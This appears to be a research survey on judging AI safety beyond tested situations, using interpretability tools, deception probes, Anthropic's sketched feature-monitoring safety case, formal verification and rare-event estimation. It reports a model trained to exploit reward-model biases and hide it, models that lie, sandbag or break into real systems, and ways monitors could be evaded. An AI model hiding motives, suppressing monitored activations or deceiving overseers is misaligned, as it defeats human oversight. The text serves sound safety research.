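Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text that had passed through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. One feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. Another feature, for secret ways into a computer system, also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. This is encouraging because going from text to images is a bigger change than many new uses would involve.

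Some features also affect what the model does. One was active when the model read a misspelled variable name in any of three programming languages, but not when it read a typo in English prose. When the researchers forced this feature to be active while the model read correct code, the model reported an error that didn't exist.

The researchers also ran a small test of deception. When asked to forget a word, Claude claims to have done so, though it can't. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. When they raised the feature to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

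Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the mere existence of a feature. A model needs some representation of lying to follow a novel, so finding a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies. It is more important to know when the feature is active. They had good evidence that the concept was present whenever one of their example features was strongly active, but they found it harder to measure how often a feature stayed inactive when its concept was present. A safety claim depends on this second measurement, because a feature that is active only when its concept is present may still be inactive in some of those cases.

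### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues created a more demanding test by training a model with a hidden motive for auditors to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The model's training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. According to these documents, the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

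In earlier work, AI agents auditing this model with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If so, it would be much less useful for finding a motive that no document describes.

Their own method translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Agents with this tool could trace the model's odd behaviour to its motive without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't reliably help.

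This is the best evidence so far that a tool can find a motive its designers gave it no examples of, but the auditors had advantages. They knew that something was wrong with the model. The translator started as a copy of that model, so it had implicit knowledge of the invented documents. It also read the layer where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. Translators trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to read.

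The translations also contain false statements. They tend to get the theme of a passage right but the details wrong, such as naming a historical source that the passage never mentions. Readers can catch these errors by checking the passage, but they can't check statements about what the model was thinking that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the translations to form hypotheses and test them in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the translations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

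Activation oracles are a similar tool that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reported that the oracles worked in settings unlike their training and at least matched the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. However, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles and found answers too vague to be wrong, confident inventions when the researchers pressed for details, and apparent successes that came from paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements on the first two problems.

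An oracle may also share the flaws of the model it starts from. *Activation oracles significantly underperform…* reports that oracles trained from a model that already had a quirk rarely identified it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translator also started from a flawed model but did find the flaw, so such tools don't always miss flaws they share. But when a tool like this gives no warning, a developer can't easily tell whether it would have found a flaw.

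### Probes and unfamiliar lies

Researchers have tested probes on new situations more thoroughly than any other internal method. They often report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The researchers also trained a general probe by having the model state simple facts after an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive. This probe averaged 0.689 across the ten sets and scored 0.374 on one. Choosing the best of many specialised probes for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, and a developer can't match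 a probe to a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

The lowest score comes from lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that a standard probe scored 0.12 on these lies, meaning it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive. Reversing the probe would give 0.88, so the activations did contain a useful signal, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of this kind of lie. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about sandbagging. A probe trained on other deception scored 0.606 and one trained on sandbagging scored 0.869, so the information was in the model but the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

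Al Zami and colleagues also show why looking inside is worthwhile. Some of the lies and some of the honest replies were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", so the words alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers found a direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. That direction separated the lies from the honest denials clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not at all on a fourth.

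Some probes work well in situations they weren't trained on. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that probes also transferred between model families and between two ways of asking for a lie. But in these tests the model lied because someone had asked it to. A model that lies without being asked may not produce the same signal.

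Average scores can also overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because a monitor can't raise too many false alarms. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes caught between 2% and 8% of unfamiliar cases at the same false-alarm rate.

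Suppose 2% of a model's replies are lies. If a probe catches 47% of lies, the best rate Al Zami and colleagues found, a reply it doesn't flag still has about a 1.1% chance of being a lie. If the probe catches only 5%, the chance is 1.9%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

### Where the examples come from

A probe's error rate is an average over a set of labelled lies. It puts no limit on errors for a kind of lie missing from that set, just as a clean test record puts no limit on failures in an untested use. A developer who uses internal evidence to avoid depending on tested situations therefore still depends on the situations in which researchers collected the lies.

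Model organisms don't remove this dependence. Researchers can train several models to lie and show that a probe detects the lying. But they have to assume that a model which learned to lie by itself would look similar inside, because nobody has a highly capable misaligned model to compare theirs with.

It is also hard to be sure that a model organism is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Showing what it believes already requires a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can detect in at least one setting, which may not include the lies they most need to find. In seven existing families of model organisms, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

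The researchers trained 13 new models whose beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One model believes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but if asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of answers had a typical accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.50–0.65 on models like this one. Guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

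Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may still be useful as one tool among several in an audit. They think current methods are far from showing, with 95% confidence, that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. Even showing that wouldn't establish an alignment claim, because a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it.

### When would the dependence on examples end?

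The claim would no longer depend on the situations tested if researchers could follow how a model produces its behaviour without first learning from examples what misbehaviour looks like inside. In principle they have the information they need, because a model's weights determine what it computes for any input. But a list of billions of weights is too long for anyone to reason about, so researchers need a much shorter description and a limit on how much it leaves out.

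*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a standard for how well researchers understand a model. If they understand it well, they should be able to write a short proof that it performs well on its training data, and better understanding should make the proof shorter. The paper applies this standard to crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers together. Features alone left too much unexplained to give a useful bound for the whole model, although they did give one within a single layer. Even a successful proof would cover only the training data, so a developer would need another proof for new inputs.

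Current tools account for much of a model's activations. The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translators explained 60–80%. But these figures are also averages over a body of text. If a tool failed completely on one word in a million, and its errors there were as large as the usual variation in activations, its score would fall by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Even a tool that explained 99.9% of the variance could therefore miss a motive that is rarely active. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with their methods would take more computation than training the model took.

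A partial account of how a model works might be enough. Chemists can predict an emerald's colour without knowing everything about the stone, as long as they know what causes the colour and that nothing else in the crystal changes it. Similarly, a developer would need to know which process inside a model leads to serious harm and that no other process could.

### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

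Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched an argument of this form. Its central claim is that the model can't sabotage the company or undermine human oversight without activating monitored features, which would trigger a detailed review. If the most worrying features, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, were active more than a handful of times, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

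This resembles the necessity premise of an inability argument, except that sabotage requires an active feature rather than an ability. If every route to sabotage activates a watched feature, nobody has to list the routes. But the argument applies only where the monitor is running, so it wouldn't cover someone who downloaded the weights and ran the model without it.

The developer first has to find the right features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* argues that this is difficult because a feature for harmful intent should almost never be active in ordinary use, and autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in their data. Researchers could look for the feature in the model before safety training, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, or in a model they have pushed to behave badly. For a less alarming feature such as deception, they could use harmless cases like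 bluffing in a party game. All these methods assume that the feature will work the same way when the model does real harm. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. A reply on the sketch's behalf agreed that finding such features was an open problem, and suggested that a combination of features might work better than a single one.

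The developer also has to show that sabotage can't happen without these features. The sketch proposes switching a feature off in a model organism to see whether the harmful behaviour stops. A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, objected that sabotage might also come from another combination of features, or from a mechanism that features don't describe well. That seems right, because the experiment shows only that one model needed the feature for one task, and a more capable model may have other ways to do it. Deliberate tampering could be even harder to rule out, since theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain planted behaviours.

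The sketch relied on only three model organisms to validate the monitoring. Another commenter guessed that even if the monitoring worked on all three, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in real use. The statistical guarantee is even weaker, because three successes in three tests rule out only failure rates above about 63% at 95% confidence (solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.63). Even that assumes the three model organisms are a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, which they aren't.

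A more favourable commenter would be convinced by a feature that proved necessary for every harmful act in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, if researchers had found it with hardly any tuning on those acts. The commenter would then be at least 80% confident of catching any particular attempt, but doubted that anyone would find such a feature.

The argument also depends on the model being unable to hide its own activations. The sketch treats that ability as implausible but states that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One commenter proposed asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models do better. Like other tests of inability, this would leave open whether the testers had tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

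Anthropic once planned to argue for safety from three largely independent kinds of evidence, one of which might have included interpretability. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said he no longer thought this plan was very workable for now.

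## Can a mathematical proof cover every possible use?

Probes and activation translators learn from examples, so they may fail on cases unlike those examples. A mathematical proof about a network doesn't need any examples. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of the statement. Let f be the function the network computes, X a set of inputs, and ψ a condition on the output, called the specification. The aim is to prove that

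ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

Such a proof, like the worst-case bound on a failure rate, still holds when the use changes, as long as the inputs stay inside X. For a language model, X could be every sequence of tokens up to the maximum length. That set is easy to define, and it contains the inputs from every present and future use. A proof could therefore cover unforeseen uses in principle, but it's hard to carry out, and writing down ψ is even harder.

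### A proof for a very small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose we want to prove that z never exceeds 3.

The simplest method calculates a range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the method puts z between −4 and 4. This range contains every possible value of z but is too wide to prove the claim. The true range is −2 to 2, because x₂ cancels out and z is just 2x₁. The method gives a wider range because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although any change in x₂ that raises one lowers the other.

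One remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact answer here. Another is to split the set of inputs into pieces, such as the four squares made by halving both ranges. In the square where both inputs are between 0 and 1, y₁ is between 0 and 2 and y₂ is between −1 and 1, so z is at most 3. No other square gives a higher bound, so the proof is complete. Halving the ranges again gives 16 squares and lowers the bound to 2.5.

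Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which make the first remedy inexact, and they have far more inputs. A small colour image can contain 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Practical tools split more selectively. But the verification problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input, and no known method is fast on all such networks.

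### Proofs about larger networks

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used in the 2025 problems. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft had 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, and for some of its problems the tools had to determine whether changes to a single pixel could alter the label. One set of problems used vision transformers, which rely on attention as language models do. These had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier. The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but they don't solve every problem.

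Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. In a standard number format, for example, a computer evaluates 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ as 0. A network that narrowly meets its specification could therefore violate it when run on a computer, even though the proof is valid for the idealised version.

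Proofs reach much larger networks when researchers design the network to be easy to verify. A network has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the sign of a score f(x) decides between two labels, then no change to the input smaller than

|f(x)| / K

can alter the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly every network without attention has such a constant. The hard part is knowing its value and keeping it small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but 50 layers with a constant of 1.5 each would give a K of over 600 million.

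In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) gave every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, which let them certify image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. They left out attention because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

Each certificate covers only a small region around one image. One of the distances Hu and colleagues report is 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an image consists of 150,528 numbers, a change of that size spread evenly over the image alters each number by about 0.0026. Such a certificate protects against an attacker who makes tiny changes to a picture, but it does little for a new use, because the inputs there usually differ from the old ones by much more.

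### What can anyone prove about a language model?

For language models, the proofs cover either a small part of a model or a small set of inputs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds how much the output of one attention head can change when its inputs vary slightly. On GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, the bounds were tighter than those of a standard method on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each bound covers only one head, and Ataei proves that certifying even one head can be NP-hard with only two tokens.

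An older line of work tries to shorten proofs by using an understanding of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input proves how accurate it is, but with 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, that takes about 16.8 million runs. Knowing the model's mechanism let the researchers prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, because a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the worst possible way.

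*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as bounding accuracy over a data distribution. Such a proof removes the sampling error from a guarantee about a distribution of uses, but the guarantee still covers only that distribution.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes complete language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. BEAVER explores the responses, starting with the most likely, and a checking program labels each finished one as acceptable or not. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.62, the unacceptable ones 0.08, and the unexplored ones 0.30. The chance of an acceptable response must then be between 0.62 and 0.92, and further exploration narrows this range.

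That is a real proof about a large model, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. To make claims about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues go back to sampling them from a distribution. They found with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky. Proving that a model is unsafe is easier than proving that it's safe, because a few bad responses are enough to show that it's unsafe.

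### Saying what counts as harm

BEAVER's guarantee is only as reliable as its checker, the program that labels the responses. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so they rely on checkers from existing benchmarks for private data, insecure code and toxic language. A better checker still couldn't always identify harm from the response alone, because a phishing email can have the same text as an honest one.

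A specification of harm therefore has to refer to the world outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

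The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, if nobody knows how fast a pump can run, the model can include every speed up to a physical limit, and a proof that holds at all those speeds will hold at the real one. But allowing more possibilities reduces what can be proved.

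The main objection is that people have to check the world model against reality, and can do so only in situations they have observed. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the supposed simulation was connected to the internet. A flawless proof that no action in the simulation would affect an outside system would not have stopped Claude from breaking into real ones. The same problem arises if a new use involves a tool or a kind of harm that the world model leaves out.

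Mathematical proof is more promising for narrow questions with clear answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggested proving that AI-written code, scaffolding and containment software meet precise specifications, but concluded that these techniques could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. A proof about containment software could still be valuable, but it would support a control argument and wouldn't cover a copy of the model running elsewhere.

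### What cheap proofs change

By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Work that once took specialists years can be quick and cheap. This removes a traditional objection to formal verification, that it takes too much skilled labour.

No prover, however good, can prove a false claim. GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse every request in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so no one could prove that it always refuses. A developer would first have to build a model for which the claim is true, as Hu and colleagues did for a claim about small changes to images. Even a true claim may have no proof short enough to write down, if it holds only because of a vast number of unrelated details in the weights.

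The checker also doesn't establish whether a theorem is the one people needed. *BlockCert* (2025) includes a Lean proof that bounds the error from replacing parts of a language model with simpler versions. To apply the bound to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the researchers had to assume a Lipschitz property they couldn't prove, and they measured the errors on a set of test prompts. The proof is correct, but the conclusion about TinyLlama depends on those prompts, and the researchers don't claim a guarantee for all inputs.

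AI could also help by drafting specifications and searching them for loopholes. People would still have to decide whether the final version matches what they mean by harm.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A proof could also be about training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous version of a system that only assigns probabilities to statements. A guardrail withholds any answer that it predicts would raise the risk of harm too much.

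A model normally learns from examples of good answers, and there are no examples for a use nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues get around this by defining the right answer to every question in advance. They start with a prior, P₀, which gives a probability to each possible account of how the world works. Given a fixed dataset D, the rules of probability then determine

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

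for any statement y and any circumstances x, familiar or not. Training minimises an objective J(Q), which is zero only when the predictor Q agrees with P on every question. If Q gives a wrong answer about an unfamiliar use, J isn't yet at its minimum, and more computation could in principle correct the error without any new data. Generalising from training to deployment has become a matter of optimising J well enough.

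This works because Bengio and colleagues also use P, rather than the real world, to judge whether the predictor is dangerous. If the dataset contains no hint that a new chemical is toxic, the ideal predictor may miss the danger as well. They say their theorems don't establish whether P reflects the relevant hazards. The method could therefore help with a new use whose dangers someone could work out from existing knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

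No real predictor will match P exactly, so the main theorem is about imperfect ones. It sorts predictors into narrow bands by their value of J, and proves that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Training can multiply a band's dangerous share by at most C. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, the theorem would still hold, but the limit would be 10%.

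The answer therefore depends on two numbers that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge nobody can compute directly in practice. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, such as the 10,000 wrong safety judgments in their example of a chatbot that harms 100 users. But a single hidden motive could make such errors occur together. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would show that R is large, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it's small.

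They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The argument therefore doesn't apply to chatbots and agents trained by reinforcement learning towards preferred future outcomes. It also requires data that distinguishes verified facts from things people have said, so that the predictor treats human goals as something to explain and doesn't adopt them. Finally, it assumes that the ideal predictor is safe enough behind its guardrail. With that last assumption and enough computation, a simpler result shows that the system becomes safe in the limit, whatever C and R are.

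The paper gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished method. It excludes misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also leaves open whether agents built on the predictor, or several interacting predictors, would be safe. Designers still have to choose which harmful event the guardrail checks for, a choice that Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question.

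### Between proof and sampling

Researchers may be able to use an existing model's weights to estimate the chance of a failure too rare to sample, without proving a strict limit. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption that made their proofs difficult. If a calculation contains 100 errors of 0.01 each, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1. If the errors are unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will typically be about 0.1. An estimate based on 0.1 is far more informative, but it's wrong if the errors are related.

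*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating the probability of a precisely defined output when inputs come from a given distribution. Ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in either case the output will almost never appear in the sample. Researchers who have the model's weights can work out which changes to an input make the output more likely, and test the changed inputs.

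Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a rare word, which appears in one prompt in 100 million. A researcher who has found the word can put it in half the test prompts, which makes it 50 million times as common as in real use. If 20% of all the test prompts then fail, the real failure rate is 20% divided by 50 million, or 4 × 10⁻⁹. A few hundred tests are enough for a rough estimate. But if a second word that the researcher missed also causes failures, the estimate will be too low, and the test results won't show the mistake.

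*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of less rare ones. If the model's score for the bad output has to pass eight levels, and one in ten of the remaining inputs passes each level, the probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The method is meant for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The paper also introduces a way to score the estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate can waste auditors' time.

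Both of these papers estimate the chance of a single token, which is a much simpler target than a harmful plan carried out over many steps. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have used a trained predictor of harmfulness to steer sampling towards rare harmful responses, but says that adapting established rare-event methods to language models is still an open challenge. These estimates also depend on a stated distribution of inputs. If people start using a model in a new way, researchers can repeat the calculation only once they can describe the new inputs.
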